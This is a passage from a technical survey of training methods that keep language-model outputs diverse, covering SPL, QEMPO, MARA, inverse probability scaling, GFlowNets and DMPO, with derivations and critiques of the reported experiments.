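The size of the advantage is uncertain. Slocum and colleagues tested 200 problems per dataset, so a lead of 4 points amounts to at most eight or nine problems. The best setting also differed between datasets. An α/β of 1.2 gave the highest score on hard MATH problems but scored below DPO on hard GSM8K problems. When they added min-p sampling to both methods, DPO did better on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did better on hard MATH problems.

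Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. On the multiple-choice tests MMLU and TruthfulQA, DPO made calibration worse than it had been after SFT. Raising α/β improved it, eventually beyond the SFT model's level, with accuracy similar to DPO's. This benefit does not depend on whole-answer temperature, because the measured answer is a single letter, and whole-answer and per-token temperature are the same for one token.

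### Whether disagreement among raters is variety or noise

With α = 1, SPL trains a model to reproduce the raters' proportions, which is desirable only if raters disagree because their tastes or opinions differ. If 20% of raters prefer a less popular ending to a story, a model that writes that ending a fifth of the time serves them well. But SPL would also train the model to give a wrong sum a fifth of the time if 20% of raters approved it without checking.

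Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate in the dialogue data they used and note that much of it is probably random error. The rate alone doesn't show how much. Two raters would disagree this often if every pair of answers split opinion about 76 to 24, or if they agreed completely on 26% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. Random choices can be harmless. For example, if raters have no preference between two synonyms, it makes sense for the model to use both.

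A small α acts like a majority vote and removes random errors along with minority tastes. Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best between α = β and α = 1, and suggested noise as one reason. But the same α applies to every prompt, so a value suited to stories will probably allow too much variation in arithmetic.

### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the goal of reproducing the raters' proportions and work backward to the objective. They look for a term S(π) such that maximizing the average of R(y) + S(π(y)) gives π(y) ∝ exp(R(y)). At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each probability must be the same constant:

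R + S(π) + π S′(π) = constant

The desired policy has R = log π plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating once more gives

π S″(π) + 2S′(π) + 1/π = 0

whose solution is S(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The last two terms add only constants to the average, so what remains is the entropy with a weight of exactly 1. In SPL's terms, this is α = 1 and β = 0.

Xiao and colleagues motivate preference matching with an example in which preferences between two answers split 51% to 49%. Maximizing reward alone produces the majority answer every time. With a neutral reference model, ordinary RLHF produces it 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. Preference matching produces it 51% of the time, whatever the reference model. Xiao and colleagues also show that changing the divergence, as f-DPO does, would not remove the reference model's influence.

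Without a reference model, however, nothing except the reward discourages nonsense. OPT-1.3B, one of the two models in the experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens. Even if every meaningless string had a reward 50 points below a good answer's, each would be only about 10^22 times less likely, so together they would have nearly all the probability. The trained OPT-1.3B did produce unnatural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, was 2,344, against about 7 for ordinary RLHF. The increase was much smaller for the larger Llama-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15, against 5.48 for ordinary RLHF.

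Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy term only for answers that the reference model finds sufficiently likely, and an ordinary KL term for the rest. To evaluate this conditional version, they sampled two answers per prompt and compared the policy's relative probabilities for them with the reward model's preference. The divergence between policy and reward model fell by 29% for Llama (from 2.23 to 1.57) and 41% for OPT (from 1.16 to 0.68). These settings were favorable, and when they scaled Llama's rewards up tenfold, the best reduction was 13%.

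In the Llama run behind the 29% figure, the conditional method's better match came with lower measured entropy, 0.79 compared with 1.05 for ordinary RLHF. These values appear to be averages per token. The average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, so the entropy of whole answers may have risen, though the added length would explain part of any increase. Xiao and colleagues did not measure whether the answers differed in content.

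### Using the same split to lower entropy

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024) use the same loss as SPL for nearly the opposite purpose in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, H-DPO, has a parameter equal to SPL's α/β, which they mostly set below 1 to concentrate the policy on its best answers. They trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01. The table gives diversity at a sampling temperature of 1 and accuracy at a temperature near zero.

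| α/β | Entropy | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.72 | 0.252 | | |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 0.293 | | |
| 1 (DPO) | 1.32 | 0.326 | 26.4% | 59.6% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.364 | 28.8% | 60.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.391 | 28.7% | 59.9% |

The parameter controls diversity as intended. The accuracy gains are small, and the one on GSM8K is within the margin of error. Reducing β in ordinary DPO from 0.01 to 0.009 gives the reward the same weight as setting α/β to 0.9, but it lowered the GSM8K score to 25.1%. This suggests that using separate weights has an effect that tuning β can't reproduce.

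Omura and colleagues also report that models with a lower α/β can be more diverse than DPO models at equal accuracy. These models stay accurate at higher sampling temperatures, which restore more variety than training removed. On GSM8K, a lower α/β also improved pass@k. The apparent conflict with SPL's results may arise because Omura and colleagues averaged over problems of all difficulties, while SPL's advantage on GSM8K was limited to hard problems. On HumanEval, where a task usually has several valid programs, α/β = 1.1 beat DPO only with more than 100 attempts.

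### Maximizing entropy under a quality constraint

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, propose a method called QEMPO that turns the trade-off into a constraint:

maximize H(π), subject to E[R(y)] ≥ R₀

where R₀ is the expected reward of the ordinary RLHF policy. The solution is π(y) ∝ exp(λR(y)), with λ just large enough to meet the constraint. Suppose answers A, B and C earn rewards 1, 1 and 0, and the reference model gives them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. With β = 0.5, RLHF gives A 87.6%, B 10.9% and C 1.5%. The QEMPO solution leaves C at 1.5% and gives A and B 49.3% each, so the expected reward is the same and the entropy is higher.

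A variant, QEMPO-KL, also keeps the policy's divergence from the reference model no larger than the RLHF policy's. Pan and colleagues trained both versions on UltraFeedback preference pairs and sampled 16 answers to each MTBench question. Each cell shows the average of the scores for variety in words, meaning and sentence structure, followed by the quality score GPT-4o gave.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
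|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.3 / 6.00 | 41.3 / 5.32 | 37.3 / 7.78 | 39.5 / 7.67 |
| RLHF | 40.4 / 6.30 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 38.0 / 7.80 |
| SPL | 42.7 / 6.29 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 37.2 / 6.71 |
| QEMPO | 42.9 / 6.54 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 39.2 / 7.84 |
| QEMPO-KL | 42.5 / 6.43 | 44.1 / 5.55 | 38.3 / 7.96 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

QEMPO's outputs were more diverse than RLHF's on all four models, by 1.2 to 2.5 points, with no loss of quality. SPL's outputs were the most diverse of any method's on Qwen2.5-7B but the least diverse on Llama-3.1-8B, where their quality also fell almost a point below the starting model's.

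The QEMPO-KL loss for preference pairs is itself an SPL loss, with α = 0.014 and β = 0.01 for the settings in the table, and QEMPO is the case α = 0.004 and β = 0. The differences between these rows must therefore come from the choice of weights or from chance. This makes it doubtful that SPL's instability comes from treating entropy and cross-entropy separately, as Pan and colleagues claim. The quality guarantee also doesn't apply to their experiments, because they set λ by hand instead of solving for the value that meets the constraint.

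In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the entropy term at first made reward fall sharply, because the model could still improve its objective by becoming more random when a wrong answer earned nothing. Pan and colleagues fixed this by applying the term only to correct answers. Pass@1 then stayed close to RLHF's, and pass@k rose above RLHF's as k grew, especially on harder datasets.

### Entropy and visible diversity

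All these objectives use entropy as a proxy for diversity, but entropy, like DivPO's probability criterion, does not distinguish a new phrasing from a new answer. Fifty equally likely ways of recommending a dog have an entropy of log 50, or 3.9, while five equally likely recommendations, each of a different animal, have an entropy of only log 5, or 1.6. SPL's gains in embedding distance and logical disagreement suggest that its extra entropy came from more than rewording, but the objective does not ensure this.

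Like embedding distance, entropy can fall because a model makes fewer errors. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) measures the entropy of correct and wrong answers separately. In its experiments, the entropy of wrong answers was usually several times higher. Suppose correct answers have an entropy of 20 and wrong answers have an entropy of 60. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, total entropy falls from about 45 to 28, even though correct answers are as varied as before. An entropy bonus or an ordinary KL penalty would work against this improvement. The paper proposes a KL penalty that applies only to the distribution of correct answers. In its experiments, this penalty preserved their entropy and limited accuracy gains less than the ordinary penalty did.

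An image generator can lose diversity without any change in its entropy. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in flow models, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps. In the reinforcement-learning version, the network predicts the average result of each step, and the sampler adds random noise of a preset size. The entropy of a step depends only on the size of this added noise and the number of dimensions, so training cannot change it. A network that turns all starting noise into nearly the same portrait has the same entropy per step as one that produces many different portraits.

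Tan and colleagues confirmed this on FLUX.dev, an open image model. They generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts and used DINO, a network that represents visual content, to measure how far apart the images were. They measured quality with PickScore, the reward model used in training.

| Training | DINO distance | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.226 |
| GRPO for flow models | 0.54 | 0.243 |
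| With ordinary entropy term | 0.53 | 0.240 |
| With perceptual entropy, weight 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.240 |
| With perceptual entropy, weight 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.235 |

The ordinary entropy term did not improve diversity. Perceptual entropy, which replaces it, measures the spread of the images after a network has encoded what they show. Adding it to the reward recovered most of the lost diversity at the lower weight and raised diversity above the starting model's at the higher weight, with some loss of quality. The runs in the table computed perceptual entropy with PickScore's image encoder, so the gain in DINO distance did not come simply from training on the test measure.

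The result does not transfer directly to language models, because their entropy per token can change during training. It also concerns only the entropy of individual steps. The entropy of the finished images may well have fallen, but Tan and colleagues could not compute it.

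## Mode-anchored rewards: giving equally good answers equal probability

While SPL and QEMPO change only the regularization and not the rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards. They first calculate how probable one answer would be relative to another if training perfectly optimized its objective.

### The ratio between two answers

Dividing the standard objective's solution for answer y₁ by the same solution for answer y₂ cancels the constant Z, and taking logarithms gives

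log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

When β is small, the reward term dominates. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would prefer the better answer only 52% of the time. But at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the best policy gives the better answer about 2.7 × 10^43 times as often as the worse one, so no user would ever see the worse one.

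If two answers have equal rewards, only the reference term remains in their probability ratio, so an answer that starts out 15 times as common as the other stays 15 times as common at every β. This is usually the case in mathematics and code, where a checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1.

When the rarer answer has the higher reward, β determines which answer the policy favors. In one simulation, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1, and their log probabilities under the reference model were −4.05 and −5.95. The difference in reward offsets the difference in log probability at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The policy switched from the common answer to the better one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. A single β cannot balance every pair of answers this way at once.

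### How MARA changes the rewards

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the method GX-Chen and colleagues propose, solves the same equation for the reward. It gives each good answer whatever reward would make it as likely as a chosen common one:

1. Set a threshold τ and treat sampled answers with a reward of at least τ as good. With a reward model, τ can be an upper percentile of the sampled rewards.
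2. Choose as the anchor, z, the good answer that is most probable under the reference model.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).
4. Leave the other rewards unchanged and train as usual.

Suppose the reference model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 2% and wrong answer C 68%. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the ordinary target is about 94% A and 6% B. Under MARA, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward rises by 0.1 · log 15, or 0.27. The target exponentiates reward divided by β, so this bonus multiplies B's weight by 15 before normalization. That cancels the 15-to-1 ratio between A and B in the reference model and leaves each at about 50%.

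At β = 0.001, the bonus is only 0.0027, but the target is still an even split. Whether training reaches it is another matter. After the KL penalty, a good answer's total score is

R(z) + β log π_ref(z) − β log π(y)

The first two terms are the same for all good answers. The last term is an entropy bonus restricted to good answers, much like the one Pan and colleagues used in mathematics. When β is small, this bonus is weak, and random variation between samples could easily outweigh it.

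MARA also ignores differences in quality above the threshold τ. If the anchor has a reward of 8 and a rarer answer has 9.5, the rarer answer's reward drops to 8 plus its bonus. The choice of τ therefore matters as much as the choice of ρ in DivPO, because with a low τ, MARA treats mediocre answers the same as excellent ones.

### Experiments with MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues first asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and print it in a fixed format. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several values of β and random seeds. Without MARA, the model ended up printing a single number in all but one run, usually 1, which was already more likely under the starting model. With MARA, the model learned the format and printed the two numbers about equally often in many runs. The method worked with both reverse and forward KL penalties.

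For open-ended answers, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, drawing five answers per prompt. They added MARA to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group. For evaluation, they drew ten answers to each of NoveltyBench's hand-written prompts and scored them with a different reward model from the one used in training. The ± values are standard errors.

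| Model | Test reward | Distinct answers (of 10) | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 ± 0.25 | 0.220 ± 0.009 |
| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 ± 0.25 | 0.193 ± 0.009 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 ± 0.24 | 0.192 ± 0.008 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 ± 0.23 | 0.186 ± 0.008 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 ± 0.26 | 0.193 ± 0.009 |

With reverse KL, MARA's lead of 0.26 distinct answers over RLOO is smaller than its margin of error. With forward KL, the lead is 0.74, about twice its standard error if the two scores are treated as independent. But no run combined forward KL with ordinary rewards, so the extra gain could come from the forward KL penalty instead of from MARA. Neither version of MARA recovered the starting model's embedding distance.

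This model lost very few distinct answers under ordinary training, so MARA had little loss to prevent. The experiment shows more clearly that MARA did not lower test reward. Both versions scored higher than RLOO on the second reward model, although RLOO had a slightly higher reward in training.

In the last experiment, on drug design, a language model generated molecules as strings of characters. GX-Chen and colleagues modified the rewards of REINVENT, an established reinforcement-learning method, and allowed 10,000 reward evaluations per run. The reward combined predicted binding to a target protein with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. The table shows how many different molecules scored above a threshold, with standard deviations over five runs. In the amide task, every step of the synthesis had to be a particular common reaction.

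| Task | Threshold | REINVENT | MARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General synthesis | 0.80 | 6,569 ± 186 | 6,834 ± 78 |
| General synthesis | 0.85 | 1,614 ± 407 | 1,796 ± 210 |
| Amide | 0.80 | 5,433 ± 184 | 5,635 ± 249 |
| Amide | 0.85 | 1,098 ± 88 | 1,235 ± 130 |

MARA found between 4% and 12% more molecules than REINVENT, but the advantage depended on how heavily training weighted the reward against the pretrained model. When GX-Chen and colleagues doubled that weight, REINVENT found more molecules in three of the four comparisons. MARA's molecules were also no more varied in structure. In the first row, MARA found 59 mutually dissimilar molecules and REINVENT found 67.

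### Equal probability for each wording

MARA's target gives equal probability to equally good strings, which can make the answers less diverse in meaning, the kind of diversity users care about. Suppose half of the reference model's answers recommend a dog, in fifty phrasings with a probability of 1% each, and 30% recommend a heron, in two phrasings with a probability of 15% each. All 52 phrasings are good answers with the same reward. Ordinary training would aim for dogs 62.5% of the time and herons 37.5%. MARA would aim to make all 52 phrasings equally likely, so dogs would get 96%.

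MARA's bonus also favors longer answers, as total log probability does in DivPO. On WildChat, MARA increased the variety of word sequences from RLOO's 0.514 to 0.543 with reverse KL and 0.568 with forward KL, but embedding distance hardly changed. MARA may therefore have varied wording more than meaning, although the rise in distinct answers under forward KL suggests that at least some of the new variety there was more than rewording.

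### Collapse beyond the ratio formula

The ratio formula does not fully explain the experiment with 1 and 2. Both numbers earned the same reward, so perfect training would have kept the starting model's proportions. Yet nearly every ordinary run dropped one of the numbers.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute such collapse to the way training maximizes expected reward. They analyze a simplified policy with one adjustable score per answer and no KL penalty. If p_i is an answer's probability and a_i is its reward minus the current average, then under continuous gradient ascent

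d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

A common answer gets a larger update than an equally good rare one because the policy samples it more often. Suppose answers A, B and C have probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the rewards for A and B are both 0.2 above average. Multiplying by each answer's probability gives an update of 0.12 for A and 0.04 for B. By the time C's probability has fallen to 1%, A has gone from three times as likely as B to about ten times as likely.

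Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the growth as exponential and the collapse as inevitable, even with entropy bonuses or KL penalties. When the good answers have equal rewards, their advantage over the average shrinks as wrong answers disappear, so the drift slows down. A KL penalty changes the objective so that the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio between those answers. But with a small β, the pull toward that ratio is weak, which could explain why ordinary runs ended so far from it.

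A second explanation is that the network may be unable to represent the target distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, the target approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers as β approaches zero. If the network cannot reproduce this distribution exactly, a small β favors whichever distribution it can represent with the fewest errors.

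In Dymetman's example, three of five possible answers are correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the three correct answers in their original proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective, because its five extra points of accuracy outweigh the penalty for concentrating on one answer. MARA changes the target, but a network that cannot represent the new target could have the same problem.

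### The unlikeliness reward

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found a related bias when they used GRPO to train a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Training usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones.

Rare proofs matter most when a user can sample many attempts. Suppose training makes correct proofs of a theorem 20% more likely. If they start at one in 512 attempts, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%, while pass@1 rises by only 0.04 percentage points. If they start at one in two, pass@512 is already practically 100%.

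The unlikeliness reward lowers the reward of the more probable correct proofs. In a group of K answers, ranked from most to least probable under the current policy, each answer earns

R(y) · (1 − 0.25 · (K − rank(y))/K)

With 32 proofs, a correct one earns about 0.75 if it is the most probable and 1 if it is the least probable, while a wrong one still earns nothing. The correction depends only on rank, so it is the same whether the most probable proof is twice or a thousand times as likely as the next. He and colleagues skip groups in which every proof is correct or every proof is wrong, so rarity alone never causes an update.

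They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. The table shows how many theorems each method solved in one pass through the data. "Updates" is the number of times training reused each batch of proofs.

| Method | Updates | KL weight | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | | | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
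| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

In the closest comparison, between the two runs with two updates per batch, the one with the unlikeliness reward solved 57 more theorems. Reusing a batch also helps rare proofs, because GRPO caps how far one batch can raise an answer's probability. Once the common proofs reach the cap, later updates act mainly on the rare ones. But the second update takes about 70 seconds per batch, while the unlikeliness reward adds almost no time. Raising the KL weight alone stopped pass@k from falling at high k but did not improve it much over the starting model.

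On 200 held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward improved results with many attempts but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. The number of unique proofs per training step fell at first and then recovered, whereas it kept falling in the other runs. After a larger training run, the model solved 88.8% of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 87.5% for DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning version. On the standard benchmark miniF2F, it scored 50.6%, compared with 51.2% for DeepSeek's version. Both differences are within the margin of error.

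### Dividing the reward by an outcome's frequency

The unlikeliness reward and MARA both use the probability of a whole string. Sinha and colleagues' correction, inverse probability scaling (IPS), instead uses the probability of an outcome, so different strings that lead to the same result count together. It divides each reward by that probability, which cancels the advantage common outcomes get from appearing more often.

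IPS estimates an outcome's probability from its share of the group. Suppose 12 of 16 answers reach correct outcome A and 4 reach correct outcome B. Each A answer earns 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and each B answer earns 1/0.25, or 4, so the rewards for each outcome total 16. IPS sets a minimum, ε, on the estimated share to prevent extremely large rewards.

With exact probabilities, training makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. If rewards are 1 or 0, correct outcomes split the probability evenly, as in MARA. But outcomes with graded rewards of 9, 8 and 1 would receive 50%, 44% and 6%, so a poor answer would still appear regularly. The shares also depend on the scale's zero point. Adding 10 to all three rewards would raise the worst outcome's share to 23%, although the differences in quality would be the same.

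A small grid experiment shows the benefit of counting outcomes. An agent could reach outcome A by 35 routes and outcome B by 7, and both gave the same reward. Making all routes equally likely would send the agent to A 83% of the time. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both outcomes early in training but ended up choosing A almost every time. IPS kept the two outcomes about equally common but used only a few of the routes to each.

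Sinha and colleagues then trained the language model Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid solutions, all of which a program can list. Each score is the share of valid solutions that appeared among the model's samples. FlowRL is another method that aims to match probabilities to rewards.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D block structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
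| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains over GRPO, but the table omits the starting model, so it is unclear how much of the gain is diversity that GRPO removed. The causal-graph result is also the best of 15 combinations of group size and ε. With ε = 0.2, the score rose from 17.6% for groups of 4 to 43.9% for groups of 16, fell to 25.6% for groups of 32, and rose again to 42.2% for groups of 64.

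### When outcomes rarely repeat

IPS needs outcomes to repeat within a group. If all 16 answers reach different outcomes, each has an estimated probability of 1/16, and every reward grows by the same factor. GRPO then cancels that factor when it normalizes rewards within the group, at least in versions that divide by the standard deviation. For stories or open-ended advice, IPS would also need a way to decide which answers count as the same.

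Sandhu, Sinha and Liu (2026), in *MIPS*, address the first problem by estimating an outcome's probability from a single sample:

P(outcome) = P(route) / P(route | outcome)

In the dog example, each of the fifty phrasings has a probability of 1%. Given that the answer recommends a dog, each phrasing has a probability of one in fifty, or 2%. Dividing 1% by 2% gives 50%, the correct probability of recommending a dog. A second model learns the denominator, the probability of a phrasing given the recommendation, from routes that the policy has taken.

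Sandhu and colleagues tested how much this denominator matters on a grid with 1,024 possible outcomes, using groups of 32. They measured the JS divergence from the reward-proportional target, which is zero for a perfect match and 0.69 at most. The divergence was 0.003 with the full method and 0.574 when they divided the reward by the probability of the route alone. Ordinary GRPO scored 0.556 and IPS 0.530. On this task, correcting for the probability of individual routes was no better than not correcting at all.

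The same pattern appeared in policies trained to build molecules from chemical reactions. In 50,000 samples per policy, GRPO produced a single distinct molecule, IPS an average of 17 and MIPS 45,794. The average molecule scored lower under MIPS than under GRPO, 4.47 against 6.54. But MIPS found 70 structurally distinct groups of molecules with scores above 7, while GRPO and IPS found none.

These tasks have precisely defined outcomes and a known set of steps that can lead to each one. To apply the method to open-ended writing, researchers would need to define when two texts express the same idea and then train a model to estimate how likely each wording of that idea is.

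## Training toward a whole distribution of answers

IPS and MIPS adjust each answer's reward so that training ends with certain proportions among the outcomes. In distribution matching, developers instead start by specifying how often the model should give each answer, then train it to reduce the distance between its own distribution and that target.

Ordinary RLHF also trains toward a whole distribution, since its objective amounts to minimizing reverse KL to a fixed target. In distribution-matching methods, the target is explicit, so developers can change either the target or the measure of distance.

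Some target distributions are calculated from rewards, using a formula that gives better answers higher probabilities. Others come from a source other than the reward, such as the percentages in an opinion survey or the one-sixth probability of each face of a fair die. These targets have to be supplied separately because a checker that accepts any whole number from 1 to 6, for example, doesn't specify how often each number should appear.

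### Required shares and the filtered model

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman introduced an early version of this approach for language models in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2021). Their target distributions can require that a stated fraction of outputs have some attribute. Suppose 20% of the biographies a model writes are about women, and its developers want 50%. The closest distribution that meets this requirement, by KL divergence from the original model, quadruples the weight of every biography of a woman and then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The relative probabilities of the biographies of women stay the same, so the change doesn't reward repeating a few of them.

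Khalifa and colleagues trained toward such targets with forward KL. Go and colleagues (2023) extended the method to any f-divergence, called it f-DPG, and found that no divergence was best in every case. Unlike the similarly named f-DPO, which changes the measure of distance from the reference model, f-DPG changes the measure of distance from the target.

If every answer must be correct, the target is the filtered model, which is the reference model with all wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest rescaled. Under binary rewards, the RLHF target approaches this distribution as β shrinks. Dymetman shows that, of the infinitely many distributions that earn the maximum reward, the filtered model is the closest to the reference model in KL.

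In the ideal case, β does not need to be very small. If the reference model is correct with probability A, the target is correct with probability μ when

β = 1 / [ log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A) ]

Reaching 90% accuracy requires β = 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it is right half the time. Reaching 99.9% from a 10% start requires β = 0.11, which is still about a hundred times the 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues call common.

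Dymetman trained a toy model to show how a small β causes collapse when the network cannot represent the target, which here is the filtered model. The toy model generates sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first and last symbols match. Its choice of last symbol depends only on the middle one, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating the previous symbol. The filtered model gives about 49% to the other six correct sequences. At β = 0.1, 97% of the toy model's outputs were 000.

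Training directly toward the filtered model with reverse KL is impossible, because that divergence is infinite for any policy that ever gives a wrong answer. Forward KL avoids this problem, and in practice minimizing it means sampling from the reference model, discarding the wrong answers and imitating the rest. In the toy experiment, the forward KL solution avoided collapse and stayed much closer to the filtered model, but it raised the share of correct sequences only from about 35% to 39%.

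Dymetman calls his account of collapse a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. He also found that a less restricted model still collapsed when β was small, even though it could represent the filtered model exactly, so the limits of the network only partly explain the collapse.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) train toward the filtered model with α-divergences, as a compromise between forward and reverse KL. On a Lean theorem-proving benchmark, their method had the best coverage of all the methods compared, and changing α traded coverage against precision.

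### Generative flow networks

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to sample finished objects in proportion to their rewards. Sampling is like water running through branching pipes, from the prompt through partial answers to complete ones. The amount of water that reaches each complete answer equals that answer's reward, and the probability of each next step is the share of the water that takes that branch.

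Suppose "heron" has a reward of 1, "dog, Max" has 2 and "dog, Rex" has 1. Four units leave the prompt, three to "dog" and one to "heron", so the model should begin with "dog" 75% of the time. Two of the three units then continue to "Max", so the model should follow "dog" with "Max" two times out of three. The complete answers have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, in proportion to their rewards.

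Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024), in *GDPO*, apply this idea to preference pairs. If F is the flow through a partial answer, a consistent network satisfies

F(prefix) · π(next token | prefix) = F(prefix with that token added)

GDPO's loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, summed over the tokens. The rewards that set the flows combine the reference model's token probabilities with a term for whether raters preferred the finished answer.

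Kwon and colleagues trained OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. The table compares GDPO with DPO at several sampling temperatures. For the win rate, GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the dataset's reference answers. The last column shows embedding distance multiplied by 100.

| Method | Temperature | Win rate | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
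| DPO | 1.0 | 51.8% ± 1.9 | 35.3 |
| DPO | 1.2 | 46.7% ± 1.8 | 42.8 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 20.6% ± 13.2 | 50.8 |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 43.7% ± 9.0 | 69.0 |

GDPO's answers were far more varied than DPO's, though its win rate is too uncertain to show how much quality it lost. GDPO compares less favorably with the SFT model from which both methods started. Its distance was 14 points higher than the SFT model's at a temperature of 1.0, but only 3 points higher at 0.8 (50.0 against 47.2), so some of the variety at the higher temperature may come from text that is becoming incoherent. GDPO also did worse than the baselines at summarization, where good answers have less room to vary.

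Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, use a flow-network loss in reinforcement learning for mathematics and code. In the notation used so far, and before some adjustments for long answers, the loss is

( log Z + log π(y) − R(y)/β − log π_ref(y) )²

with β = 1/15 and rewards standardized within each group. A small network learns to predict log Z from the prompt.

The loss is zero when π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)/Z, which has the same form as the ordinary RLHF target. For answers drawn from the current policy, the average gradient is twice the gradient of reverse KL to that target. The log Z term drops out because the average of ∇ log π is zero, so the extra network acts as a baseline, much as the group mean does in GRPO. Since the target is not new, any advantage over GRPO probably comes from the strength of the KL penalty and other training details.

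Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL outperformed GRPO by an average of 10.0% and PPO by 5.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, and that its solutions were substantially more diverse. Other groups have not found such a clear advantage. FlowRL trailed GRPO on two of Sinha and colleagues' three HypoSpace tasks, and on mathematics in the experiments on DMPO, a later method.

### DMPO: matching shares within a group

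*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that FlowRL remains prone to collapse because it still minimizes reverse KL. FlowRL does minimize reverse KL, as Zhu and colleagues also say. It uses this direction because training can draw samples from the policy but not from the target. But GX-Chen and colleagues' objection also applies here. If the policy can represent the target and training succeeds, both directions of KL lead to the same distribution.

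Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO) tries to approximate forward KL by comparing distributions only over the K answers in a group. The target share of answer i is

p_i = exp(R_i/α) / Σ_j exp(R_j/α)

where a smaller α favors the best answers more strongly. The policy's share, q_i, has the same form but uses the answer's average log probability per token in place of R_i/α. Averaging keeps long answers from having tiny shares merely because they contain more tokens. DMPO adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss:

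loss = GRPO loss + λ · (1/K) · Σ (p_i − q_i)²

The second term uses squared error, whose gradient stays bounded. Forward KL would be the natural choice, but its gradient contains the ratio p_i/q_i, which can grow without limit when the policy gives an answer almost no probability.

Suppose four attempts at a route-planning problem earn the rewards below, where the fourth route is invalid. The log probabilities are invented.

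| Answer | Reward | Target share, α = 1/15 | Target share, α = 1 | Average log probability | Policy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 69.1% | 31.1% | −0.2 | 28.2% |
| B | 0.8 | 15.4% | 28.1% | −0.3 | 25.5% |
| C | 0.8 | 15.4% | 28.1% | −0.5 | 20.9% |
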